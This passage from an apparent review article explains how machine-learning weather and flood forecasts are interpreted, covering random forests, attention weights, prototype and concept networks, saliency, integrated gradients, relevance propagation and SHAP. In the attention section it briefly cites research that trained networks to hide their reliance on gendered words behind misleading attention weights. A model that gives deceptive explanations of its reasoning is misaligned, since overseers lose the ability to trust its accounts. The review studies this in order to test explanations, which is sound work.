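Much of what the maps showed made physical sense. CAPE and forecast rainfall generally raised the probabilities. Heat and moisture variables had more influence than wind variables, and the difference was largest in late summer and smaller in the cool season. The height at which rising air forms cloud mattered more for tornadoes than for hail, in line with earlier research on tornadoes.

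The contributions peaked in the afternoon and evening, when most severe storms occur. Mazurek considers this remarkable because the training data include no time of day. It is less surprising given that each input always refers to the same hour of the forecast day, so the model can learn that the afternoon inputs are the useful ones without a time label.

Other results did not match research on storms, which links tornadoes to wind shear in the lowest kilometre and hail to shear through a deeper layer. In the forests, the shallower shear variable contributed more to hail forecasts and the deeper one more to tornado forecasts. Mazurek suggests that the cause could be flaws in the training, gaps in scientists' understanding of shear, or the thinning of both layers over high ground, but could not tell which was responsible. Tree interpreter showed how the forests had used shear, but not why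 training had produced that pattern.

The choice of method also changed the ranking of inputs. Forecast rainfall was among the largest contributors according to tree interpreter, but had low Gini importance in earlier work on the same system. Gini importance covers every split made in training, while Mazurek counted contributions only where the forecast probability passed a threshold, such as 2% for tornadoes two days ahead. A forecaster who saw only one of the rankings could easily assume it reflected the forest alone, when it also depends on the scoring method.

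The same value of a variable could also contribute very different amounts to the forecast. CAPE tended to raise hail and wind forecasts once it passed about 1,500 joules per kilogram, but at many grid points it contributed almost nothing, whatever its value. Mazurek attributes this to the forests having learned that instability alone, without shear or rain, does not produce severe storms. In an additive model, a forecaster could read CAPE's contribution from a single curve, but in a random forest it depends on the other inputs.

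The decomposition is still useful to a forecaster. For 29 November 2022, the system, called CSU-MLP, predicted tornadoes around Louisiana, Arkansas and Mississippi. At mid-afternoon, CAPE raised the probability there and lowered it further north-east. A forecaster who thought the numerical model had too much CAPE could see which part of the warning area to doubt. The abstract of the journal version, *Can Ingredients-Based Forecasting Be Learned?*, describes tree interpreter as "effectively making the CSU-MLP physically interpretable". That is a reasonable description of the forest and tree interpreter together, but the forest itself is no easier to read.

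The inputs are becoming more opaque too. In *Postprocessing Global AI Weather Prediction Models for Severe Weather Forecasting*, Hill and White (2025) used output from the global AI weather models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet as input to the same type of forest. Even a complete explanation of such a forest would not show how the neural network produced those inputs.

### How attention weights work

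Attention is a calculation that lets a neural network combine several inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs themselves. Networks called transformers consist largely of attention layers. Suppose a network forecasts fire from three days of weather. For each day *i*, it computes two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It also computes a query *q*, which represents what it is trying to predict. It multiplies the query and each key element by element, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of their length *d* to get a score. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these to average the values:

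sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

If the scores for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Monday's large weight doesn't mean that the forecast depends mostly on Monday. Suppose each day's value is a single number added to the log-odds of fire, and the values are 0, 1.1 and −3. Monday's value then adds nothing to the log-odds, even though Monday has the largest weight.

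| Day | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output if the day is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.24 | 1.1 | 0.27 | −0.36 |
| Wednesday | 0.09 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.30 |

The output with all three days is zero. Without Monday, the network divides Monday's weight between the other two days and the output is still zero. Without Wednesday, which has the smallest weight, the odds of fire rise by about 35%. The weights also don't show that Tuesday raises the odds and Wednesday lowers them, because a weight is never negative.

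Real networks stack attention layers, so from the second layer on, the position labelled "Monday" already contains information from other days. Most also add each layer's input to the output of its attention step, and the attention weights do not reflect this added input.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on language models debated this first. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested networks on tasks such as judging whether a film review was favourable. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word. They could often shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, and still get nearly the same prediction. This can happen when the values being weighted are similar. If all three days in the fire example had a value of 0.5, the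 output would be 0.5 with any weights.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each prediction, whereas a real network learns to produce its weights along with the rest of the model. Finding alternative weights for one review therefore doesn't show that a trained network would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests for a particular model. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones, which hardly affected accuracy on some tasks, so the attention there could not have explained much. They also trained networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention, and found that the new weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones.

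The reply shows that attention can carry real information about a task, but whether it does has to be tested. It does not establish that a reader can take a weight at face value, and later work made that harder to defend. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to give very little attention to gendered words while still using them, and the weights misled people about whether the predictions depended on gender. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues found a real case like the Monday example in the language model BERT, where large weights often fell on punctuation and sentence separators whose values were so small that they added little to the output.

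### Attention in wildfire and storm forecasts

Vu and colleagues use the model in *Capturing and interpreting wildfire spread dynamics*, by Masrur and colleagues (2024), as their example of an intrinsically interpretable attention model, and call it a transformer for next-day prediction. *Deep Learning for Wildfire Risk Prediction* (2024) describes two models that add attention to a ConvLSTM, a network for sequences of maps, and predict the spread of a fire over ten days. One of them uses attention to score the input variables, and readers may take those scores as an explanation.

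According to their abstract, Masrur and colleagues' predicted fire fronts were accurate and consistent with what scientists know about how fires spread. This checks skill and physical plausibility. To check faithfulness, they would have to set the attention weights equal, or remove the variables with the largest weights, and see whether the forecast changes as the weights imply. The abstract mentions no such test. Yang and colleagues' survey includes a similar case, a temperature model by Suleman and Shridevi (2022) whose interpretability rests on agreement with domain knowledge. Other researchers use attention without claiming that it explains the forecast. *Assessment of deep learning models integrated with weather and environmental variables* (2025) tested a ConvLSTM with attention on the 2023 Maui fires because attention might improve its accuracy.

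Hua, Sobash and colleagues (2025) used a post-hoc method, rather than attention weights, to explain a transformer that forecasts severe storms. The network, described in *Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing*, reads eight days of forecasts for a location and gives a probability of severe weather for each day. NSF NCAR, a US research centre, runs transformers of this type on a daily 104-member ensemble, according to its *Medium-range Real-time Convective Hazard Forecasts*.

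The attention weights in Hua and colleagues' network would not have been enough, because they cannot show which variable mattered. The network mixes humidity, temperature, wind and the other variables together before the first attention layer, so the weights only connect days. There are four layers with eight sets of self-attention weights each. The forecast for a given day can draw only on that day and earlier ones, which leaves 36 weights per set, or 1,152 for one location.

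Hua and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which attributes the forecast to the inputs relative to an average state. For day 5, the conditions forecast for that day mattered most, with smaller contributions from the days before. More moisture near the ground raised the probability when it came in the preceding days but lowered it on the day itself, a change of sign that attention weights could not have revealed. This puzzling pattern appeared across most of their models and lead times, and Hua and colleagues suggest that storms already under way might explain it.

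### What can be read directly

A practical test of transparency is to change one input and try to work out the new forecast from the part of the model being examined. A person can do this by hand with a coefficient, a curve or a shallow tree. An attention weight fails the test because changing the input changes the weights as well as the values they multiply. An importance score fails because it doesn't show whether the input raises or lowers the forecast, and it doesn't describe any particular case. A contribution from tree interpreter is an exact record of the path a case took, but a changed input may send the case down a different path, so the program has to run again.

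By this test, random forests and attention networks are opaque models with some readable parts. Vu and colleagues treated their own models this way, using SHAP to explain both the forest and the transformer.

| Model | Readable directly | Needs a post-hoc method |
|---|---|---|
| Single shallow tree | The full path from inputs to forecast | Nothing, for a single forecast |
| Boosted trees with one input each | One curve per input, which add up to the forecast | Nothing, for a single forecast |
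| Random forest | The path through any one tree | The size and direction of each input's effect on the average |
| Boosted trees with several inputs each | The correction made by any one tree | The size and direction of each input's effect on the sum |
| Attention network | Which inputs the design rules out, such as later days | The size and direction of each input's effect, including any effect that the weights seem to show |

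## Can a deep network be built to show its own reasoning?

Some designs insert a readable step near the end of a deep network. The early layers, called the encoder, turn the weather map into long lists of numbers. The model then condenses these into a few quantities that a person can picture or name, such as "resembles the tropics on 18 November 1914" or "snowmelt", and computes its output from them. A person can work through this last calculation by hand, as with a regression, but not the encoder's calculations. The value of these designs therefore depends on whether the quantities represent what they appear to represent.

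### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies a case by its resemblance to stored pieces of the training data. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the weighted similarities.

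A sparrow's head is evidence wherever it appears in the picture, but a low-pressure system brings rain only to certain places. In *This Looks Like That There*, Barnes, Barnes and colleagues (2022) therefore added location to the calculation and called the result ProtoLNet. The encoder divides the map into a coarse grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, *z*. Each prototype is a list of the same length, *p*. Their similarity depends on the distance between them:

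similarity = ln[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For each prototype, the network multiplies the similarity at every patch by a learned weight for that location and keeps only the largest result. It then adds up the results for each class:

points for a class = Σ (final weight × largest location-weighted similarity)

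Suppose a network has to predict whether Portugal will have extreme rain, and one prototype shows a deep trough of low pressure. A patch west of Portugal is at a distance of 1 from the prototype, which gives a similarity of ln 2 = 0.69. A patch over the Black Sea is at a distance of 0.5, which gives ln 5 = 1.61. ProtoPNet would keep the higher similarity, from the Black Sea. ProtoLNet first multiplies each similarity by a location weight. If the weights are 2 for the patch near Portugal and 0.1 for the one over the Black Sea, the results are 1.39 and 0.16, so it keeps the patch near Portugal. With a final weight of 1.5, that patch adds about 2.1 points to "extreme rain". The network predicts the class with the most points, and because the sum has no constant term, every point comes from a prototype.

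Training cycles through three stages. The first adjusts the prototypes, the location weights and usually the encoder to reduce classification errors. Extra loss terms pull prototypes toward patches from their own class and away from patches of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a real training map of the same class. This nearly always lowers accuracy, but without it there would be no map to show for the prototype. The third stage adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that discourages arguments of the form "this does not look like that".

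Barnes and colleagues tested the network on the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pulse of cloud and rain that moves east through the tropics over 30 to 60 days. The task was to use one day's maps of cloud and wind to classify the oscillation by its current phase or as inactive. The network classified 73% of unseen days correctly, compared with about 11% for guessing, and a version without location weights never passed 30%. For 14 October 2008, the prototype that contributed most to the classification came from 18 November 1914. Both days had strong convection over the western Indian Ocean, with easterly winds above it and westerly winds below. A forecaster can look up both maps and dispute the comparison if they seem too different.

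### Prototypes in forecasting

Gordillo (2024), in *Application of an Interpretable Prototypical-Part Network to Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Climate Prediction*, used ProtoLNet to forecast two weeks ahead rather than to identify the current phase. The network used maps of tropical rainfall to predict whether the temperature in Anchorage, Alaska, would be in the coldest, middle or warmest third of the local range. Because the observational record is short, Gordillo trained it on 350 years of weather simulated by a climate model. Several of the prototypes for cold resembled La Niña, a cooling of the tropical Pacific that earlier research had linked to cold in Alaska.

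Since each prototype is a stored patch, Gordillo could swap the simulated ones for their closest matches in 62 years of ERA5 without retraining anything else. The network still did better than chance on real weather, and every prototype now had a real date. For example, the rainfall of 13 February 1971 became evidence for cold in Vancouver. Dated prototypes are useful to a forecaster, but the "cold" class covers a third of all days, so the result provides little evidence about skill on extremes.

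A related design compares whole weather maps directly, without an encoder. In *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, a study of temperature and jet-stream forecasts weeks ahead, Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025) trained a network to learn weights for where on the map similarity matters. They used these weights to pick similar past states from climate-model simulations, then based their forecasts on what followed those states. A person can see both the weights and the matches.

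In ProtoLNet, each prototype covers all the variables at once, so the score doesn't show whether the cloud or the wind produced the match. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) gives each variable its own prototypes and tests this on the Madden–Julian oscillation too, with fewer years of data and a different definition of the phases. Its network was right 55.3% of the time, against 52.5% for an ordinary network with the same encoder and 51.5% for one with joint prototypes. On one test day, a cloud pattern from 30 March 2014 contributed 2.2 points and an upper-level wind pattern from another date contributed 0.8.

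*Interpretable Prototype-Conditioned Adaptation for Weather Forecasting* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoCast, a system from November 2026 that forecasts whole weather maps up to 12 hours ahead. ProtoCast matches the recent weather at each location with stored patterns. Each matching pattern adds its own small correction to the network's internal numbers, so a person can separate the patterns' contributions to those numbers. A person can't separate their contributions to the forecast temperature, because later layers mix the variables and locations together.

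ProtoCast had smaller errors than ten other networks for pressure, wind and temperature on data from a typhoon region. Over ten forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri in 2023, it also located the storm's centre more accurately, on average, than the only other model compared. But the prototypes account for little of this accuracy. An ordinary opaque network produces most of the forecast, and the prototypes explain only an adjustment to it. When Li and colleagues removed this adjustment, the squared error rose by about 3% for pressure and by about 1% or less for wind and temperature.

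### Can a prototype mislead?

A prototype can look meaningful when it isn't, because the network compares lists of numbers while a person compares pictures. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the actual prototypes would probably be incomprehensible. Their explanations show pictures of the part of the training map that fed into each list. Two maps that look alike to a forecaster may have very different numbers in the network, or may match because of something the forecaster hasn't noticed.

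The patches can also be very large. Narayanan and Bergen's encoder reduces their map of the tropics to a two-by-five grid, so each patch covers at least 50 degrees of longitude. An area that size can contain several weather systems, and the score does not show which of them mattered.

Some prototypes look wrong. Most of Barnes and colleagues' prototypes for phase 1 were over the middle of the Pacific, although convection in that phase is normally over the western Indian Ocean. They suspect that the network was using wind signals from an event that was forming or dying out. Narayanan and Bergen also tested a network on handwritten digits, using their own labelling rule so that they knew the right answer. The network was 97.8% accurate, yet its most frequent top-scoring prototype for the label 8 was a picture of a 2. Narayanan and Bergen (2024) report in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable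 AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* that bird classifiers' prototypes that resembled several species tended to show the background, and that developers had to prune them.

The designers' main reply is that the network computes its answer from these similarities. If a prototype is over the wrong ocean, developers can see that the oddity is in the model and investigate it. A post-hoc explanation with the same oddity would leave them unsure whether the model or the explanation was at fault. This is a good defence of the scores, but it doesn't establish which features of two patches led the network to score them as similar.

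Developers can partly test whether a network's explanations reflect how it makes its forecasts. When Narayanan and Bergen added a fourth variable made of random noise, the prototypes for that variable received weights close to zero. Li and colleagues deleted individual contributions from ProtoCast and recomputed the forecast. Removing the largest temperature contribution increased the local error more than removing another one at random. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the agreement with known physics that studies of attention often rely on. It shows that the contribution mattered, but not that it mattered for the reason a forecaster would give after looking at the matching map. A more direct test would be to weaken the feature the forecaster has in mind, such as the low-level wind, and check whether the similarity falls.

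### Concept-based models

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named quantities and then makes its prediction from those alone. A flood model might estimate rain intensity, soil wetness and snowmelt rate, then forecast the river's flow as a weighted sum of these. If a field report shows that the soil is wetter than the model estimated, a forecaster can enter the higher value and recalculate the flow. Hybrid models get some of their named quantities from physical equations instead.

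To learn the concepts, the model needs training cases labelled with them. Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, say that such labels don't exist for floods. Their dataset, Caravan, has millions of daily records from thousands of river basins, and an expert would have to weigh 65 interacting inputs to label a single event. They therefore used an algorithm to find the concepts and named them afterwards.

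The researchers started with a trained LSTM, a network that reads a sequence of days and carries a memory from each day to the next. It predicts river flow from a year of weather and 51 fixed properties of the basin, such as slope and land cover. From 5,203 basins, they took the 10% of days with the highest flow and used SHAP to score how much each input contributed to the LSTM's prediction. This gave more than 5,000 scores per case for the weather inputs alone. They used these scores to summarize how strongly each input raised or lowered the prediction, when, and whether the effect came from one day or many. A clustering algorithm sorted the cases into six groups based on these summaries.

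| Name given to the group | Main inputs behind the LSTM's prediction |
|---|---|
| Subsurface flow | Shallow groundwater and slope; recent rain counts against it |
| Delayed snowmelt | Snow cover and temperature |
| Steep saturated runoff | Steep slopes and rain two to four weeks earlier |
| Rainfall-runoff | Rain in the past week and slope |
| Wet-soil storms | Rain on soil that is already moist |
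| Convective flash flood | Rain in the past two days and steep slopes |

Next, they trained a small network to read the LSTM's internal state and give the probability *p* of each concept. A final step turns the six probabilities into a flow:

flow = b + W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₆p₆

Another network sets *b* and the weights *W* from the basin's fixed properties, because the same storm produces more runoff on steep rock than on flat, sandy soil. Suppose one basin has *b* = 1, a weight of 8 for flash floods and a weight of 5 for wet-soil storms. For an event that is 70% flash flood and 30% wet-soil storm, the predicted flow is 1 + (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 5) = 8.1 millimetres a day.

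Although its formula is readable, the six-concept model is a post-hoc explanation of the LSTM. Its concepts come from SHAP scores for the LSTM, its probabilities come from the LSTM's internal state, and it is trained to match the LSTM's prediction rather than the measured flow. The LSTM therefore has to run first, and any flaw in the SHAP scores carries over to the concepts.

The reported skill therefore measures how closely the six-concept model imitates the LSTM. Levinkopf and colleagues use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average flow. In the median basin, the six-concept model scored 0.70 against the LSTM's predictions for 2018–2020. The LSTM scores about 0.60 against real rivers. A version of the six-concept model with one set of weights for all basins scored only 0.25, so the adjustment for each basin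 is essential.

They also report that their model beat a "black-box" alternative, which scored 0.60. This alternative received the same six probabilities and basin properties and differed only in how it combined them. The result shows that a weighted sum is a good way to use the six concepts, but not that a transparent model can forecast floods better than an LSTM.

Concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. If a model learns its concepts and its forecast together, it might output 0.62 for snowmelt instead of 0.60, with the difference encoding something about the wind. Levinkopf and colleagues reduced this risk by training the concept network only on the group labels and freezing it before they fitted the flow, so its training did not reward encoding extra information.

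The formula still allows leakage. If two events in the same basin both have a 100% probability of being flash floods, the model gives them the same flow, even if one is far larger. It can give them different flows only if their probabilities differ, so a probability meant to show the type of flood may partly reflect its size. One could test for this by rounding each event to its most likely concept, refitting the weights and measuring how far the agreement with the LSTM falls. The study's comparisons do not include this test.

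The team also describes the names as candidate labels, although a hydrologist on the team checked them against sample events. It warns that a plausible explanation could accompany a systematic error by the LSTM, and advises reading the explanations alongside the record of past errors.

### Models built on circulation patterns

Meteorologists often summarize the atmosphere with a few recurring circulation patterns, called weather regimes. In 2025, Spuler and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to find patterns informative about extreme rain in Morocco. *Identifying probabilistic weather regimes targeted to a local-scale impact variable* (2024) has a similar aim. The patterns that best summarize pressure maps overall may reveal little about rain in one country, so the training has to take rain into account.

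A variational autoencoder compresses each map into a few hidden numbers and then rebuilds the map from them. To aim it at a local hazard, a developer can minimize a loss with three parts:

loss = error in the rebuilt map + departure of the hidden numbers from a chosen distribution + λ × error in the predicted rain

If the chosen distribution has several peaks, each peak can become a regime, and the model gives every day a probability of belonging to each regime. The parameter λ controls the trade-off between predicting the rain and representing recognizable states of the atmosphere. When λ is zero, the model does not use the rain data. When λ is very large, the hidden numbers may predict the rain well but no longer correspond to recognizable atmospheric states.

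A forecaster can look at the average map for each regime and at how often extreme rain occurred under it. If extreme rain follows on 12% of days in one regime and 1% in another, a day assigned 80% to the first and 20% to the second has a 9.8% chance of extreme rain. The forecaster can check that calculation but cannot see how the encoder arrived at the 80%.

### Are these networks harder to train?

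Cynthia Rudin, who supports these designs, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a prototype network is harder to train than an ordinary one because the field has not yet developed the necessary tricks. She adds that the finished networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from.

In the weather studies, prototype networks mostly did about as well as ordinary ones, or better. On artificial maps of high and low pressure, Barnes and colleagues' prototype network, ProtoLNet, scored 96% and the ordinary network 98%. On the Madden–Julian oscillation, ProtoLNet scored 73% and the ordinary network 58%, but the ordinary network was more often slightly ahead in six further runs with other random seeds. Gordillo trained both kinds of network 50 times from different random starts. ProtoLNet did better than chance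 in 27 runs and learned nothing useful in the other 23, while the ordinary network did better than chance in 8. Both studies suggest that limiting a network to a few patterns stops it from learning chance patterns in the data.

Narayanan and Bergen tried to save effort by adding prototypes to an already trained network. On satellite images of land use, accuracy was 87.0% with the encoder left unchanged and 91.7% when they let it adjust, against 94.5% for the ordinary network. Even with the encoder unchanged, the prototypes replace the original final layer, so the result is a new model and not an explanation of the old one. Another option is to fix the encoder's filters in advance, as a scattering network for heatwaves does. *XAI4Extremes* (Wei, Bora and colleagues, 2025), which used post-hoc methods to study heatwaves in Indochina, lists effective self-explaining models for data that vary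 in space and time as an open problem.

Rare events make prototypes harder to learn, because each prototype has to come from a real case of its class. If the training data contain only a dozen extreme floods, the network can store little more than those floods, and an unprecedented one may resemble none of them. Every similarity score would then be low, which a forecaster could take as a sign that the model has no precedent to rely on. But this only works if the encoder represents the new flood as different from the stored ones, and nobody can check that by reading the prototypes.

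## How do post-hoc methods explain an opaque forecast?

Most forecasting networks have no readable step such as a prototype or a named concept, so people have to explain them post hoc. Some methods calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input. Others remove or shuffle inputs and rerun the model, or fit a simpler model to its outputs. These methods often give different numbers for the same forecast, even when they all work correctly, because they measure different things.

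### A forecast with two inputs

A model with two inputs is enough to show most of the differences. Suppose it gives each day a heat score:

f = 2a + b + 3ab

Here *a* is the strength of the anticyclone and *b* is the dryness of the soil, both in standard deviations above average. The product 3ab represents a real effect. Dry soil has little water to evaporate, so more of the sunshine under an anticyclone heats the air.

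On a day with a = b = 1, the score is 6. The anticyclone alone would have given 2, and the dry soil alone 1. The other 3 points appear only when both are present, and the formula does not determine which input should get credit for them. With a real network, analysts could not read the formula and would have to work from the network's outputs and gradients.

### Saliency and adjoint models

Saliency is the gradient of the output, which is the sensitivity to each input *x*ᵢ:

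saliencyᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, ∂f/∂a = 2 + 3b = 5 and ∂f/∂b = 1 + 3a = 4. If the anticyclone were 0.1 stronger, the score would rise by 0.5. These derivatives do not divide the score of 6 between the two inputs, and computing them requires no reference input.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used saliency to explain how networks classify photographs. They approximated the network near one photograph with a linear function, took the gradient as its coefficients, and coloured each pixel by the size of its coefficient, ignoring the sign. A small change to the brightest pixels would alter the result most. For colour photographs, they kept only the largest value at each pixel. On a weather map, keeping only the largest value would hide whether humidity or wind mattered at a location.

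The adjoint models of numerical weather prediction compute the same quantity. A physics-based model moves the atmosphere forward in many short steps. For each step, a tangent linear model approximates how a small change in the state before the step alters the state after it. The adjoint model is the transpose of the tangent linear model and runs through the steps in reverse. If *J* is the chosen forecast quantity, x₀ is the initial state and xₙ is the state after *n* steps, then

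∂J/∂x₀ = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … Mₙᵀ ∂J/∂xₙ

where Mₖ is the matrix of derivatives for step *k* and ᵀ marks its transpose. Suppose one unit of soil dryness today makes tomorrow 0.8°C warmer, and each extra degree tomorrow makes the following day 1.5°C warmer. The sensitivity of the second day's temperature to today's soil is then 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2°C. A real model has millions of variables, so the matrices add up the effects over every route from the initial state to *J*.

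The adjoint gives the sensitivities to ten million initial values in one backward run, whereas measuring them by trial and error would require ten million slightly altered forecasts. Higgs and colleagues describe several uses of the adjoint. Doyle and colleagues (2012) took *J* to be the kinetic energy in a chosen region, to find which changes in the initial state most affect how a tropical cyclone forms and strengthens. Kleist and Morgan (2005) studied a poorly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast in January 2000 using several choices of *J*, including forecast error, low-level rotation and vertical motion.

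Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which applies the same chain rule to compute how the error depends on the network's weights. To get saliency, a developer keeps the weights fixed and computes how the output depends on the inputs. Saliency is therefore the neural-network counterpart of adjoint sensitivity. It is much easier to obtain, because standard software differentiates a network automatically, while teams have to write and maintain the adjoint of a physics-based model. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a report for the EU's Destination Earth initiative, cautions that a network's sensitivities reflect the statistical relationships it learned, which need not follow physical laws.

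A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example that is easy to adapt to weather. Suppose a heat index rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature anomaly goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 however hot it gets. At an anomaly of 2 the gradient is zero, although heat is the only reason the index is high. Probabilities cause a milder form of this problem. In a logistic model, the gradient at a probability of 99% is about 25 times smaller than at 50%, so saliency can look weakest for the most confident warnings. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead avoids this shrinkage.

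### From gradients to attributions

Input times gradient multiplies each sensitivity by the value of the input:

attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model with no constant term, input times gradient gives each input's exact contribution. On the hot, dry day, it gives 5 for the anticyclone and 4 for the soil, the same as saliency, because both inputs equal 1. With a stronger anticyclone (a = 2), saliency would be 5 for the anticyclone and 7 for the soil, while input times gradient would be 10 and 7.

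The contributions of 5 and 4 add up to 9, but the score is only 6. Each gradient is the slope on a day when the other input is already high, so the method gives both inputs full credit for the 3 points they produced together.

Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

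attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The path from average conditions, (0, 0), to the hot, dry day passes through the points (t, t). Along it, the gradient for the anticyclone is 2 + 3t, which averages 3.5, and the gradient for the soil is 1 + 3t, which averages 2.5. The two averages add up to 6, the difference between the score and the reference score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The method also handles the flat heat index. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full index of 1.

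Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points, usually 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. In the example, taking ten equal steps and using the gradient at the end of each gives 3.65 and 2.65, for a total of 6.3. With 100 steps, the total is 6.03. Developers can therefore use the total to check whether they took enough steps.

Any path from the reference to the actual day would also give the correct total. The attributions are (2, 4) if the anticyclone rises first and then the soil dries, and (5, 1) in the opposite order. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same method, but each set fixes the path and the class of methods in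 advance. Integrated gradients is therefore a reasonable convention, and other choices remain open.

The straight line can also pass through weather that never happens. For example, the midpoint between a map with a storm over Ireland and a map with a storm over Denmark is a map with two weak storms. The network may respond strangely to such a map, but its gradient there still counts towards the average.

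### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a method that passes the output itself back through the network. It begins by assigning the whole output to the last neuron as "relevance". Each neuron then hands its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

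Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / Σₕ zₕₖ) · Rₖ

Here zᵢₖ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *k* in the next layer, and *h* runs over all the neurons that feed *k*. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance that reaches the inputs adds up to the forecast, apart from small losses that depend on the network.

Suppose a small network forecasts 6 mm of rain from humidity and warmth. Its first hidden neuron receives 3 from humidity and 1 from warmth, and adds 8 mm to the forecast. Its second receives 2 from warmth and subtracts 2 mm. A post-hoc method can work backwards from the forecast, dividing each neuron's contribution, or relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied. The first neuron's relevance of 8 splits into 6 for humidity and 2 for warmth, and the second neuron's −2 goes to warmth. Humidity gets a total of 6 and warmth gets 0, because the 2 mm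 that warmth adds through the first neuron cancels the 2 mm it subtracts through the second.

The rule above fails when the contributions to a neuron add up to zero, because it divides by their sum. The epsilon rule avoids this by adding a small number to that sum. Another popular rule, alpha-1-beta-0, passes relevance only through positive contributions. In the rain example, it gives all 6 mm to the first neuron and ends with 4.5 mm for humidity and 1.5 mm for warmth. Warmth now looks like a cause of the rain, although it had no net effect. The gamma rule favours positive contributions but keeps the negative ones.

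The rules vary this much because Bach and colleagues defined the method by constraints, mainly that relevance is conserved, and many algorithms satisfy them. Choosing a rule also implicitly fixes a reference. In many common networks, the basic rule gives the same or nearly the same result as input times gradient and shares its reference of zero. On the Lorenz-63 network, Higgs and colleagues found that the epsilon rule correlated with input times gradient at 0.95, but alpha-1-beta-0 at only 0.68. They think alpha-1-beta-0 can suit studies of what drives an extreme, such as heavy rain, but advise against it when a forecast can go up or down, because it discards the opposing evidence.

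Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can compute the same function and still receive different relevance scores, because the method depends on how the neurons are arranged. Gradients do not have this problem. However, a developer who wants to check the internal workings of a particular network may want an explanation that depends on them.

Relevance propagation and saliency can give very different explanations of the same network. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020), in *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, applied both methods to a network that estimates what a weather radar would show from three infrared satellite channels and a map of lightning. Relevance propagation, with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, showed that the network relied on nearby lightning if there was any, and otherwise on dense cloud and cloud edges. Saliency gave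 almost the same result for every case they examined, which was that adding lightning would raise the estimate fastest. That result was correct, but it revealed nothing about how the network made its estimates where there was no lightning.

### SHAP

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. For a model with *M* inputs, the attribution to input *i* is

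φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in *S*. f(S) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. If the anticyclone comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and the soil then raises it to 6. If the soil comes first, it adds 1 point and the anticyclone adds 5. The averages are 3.5 for the anticyclone and 2.5 for the soil. Each input gets the points it adds alone plus half of the 3 extra points that appear only when both are present.

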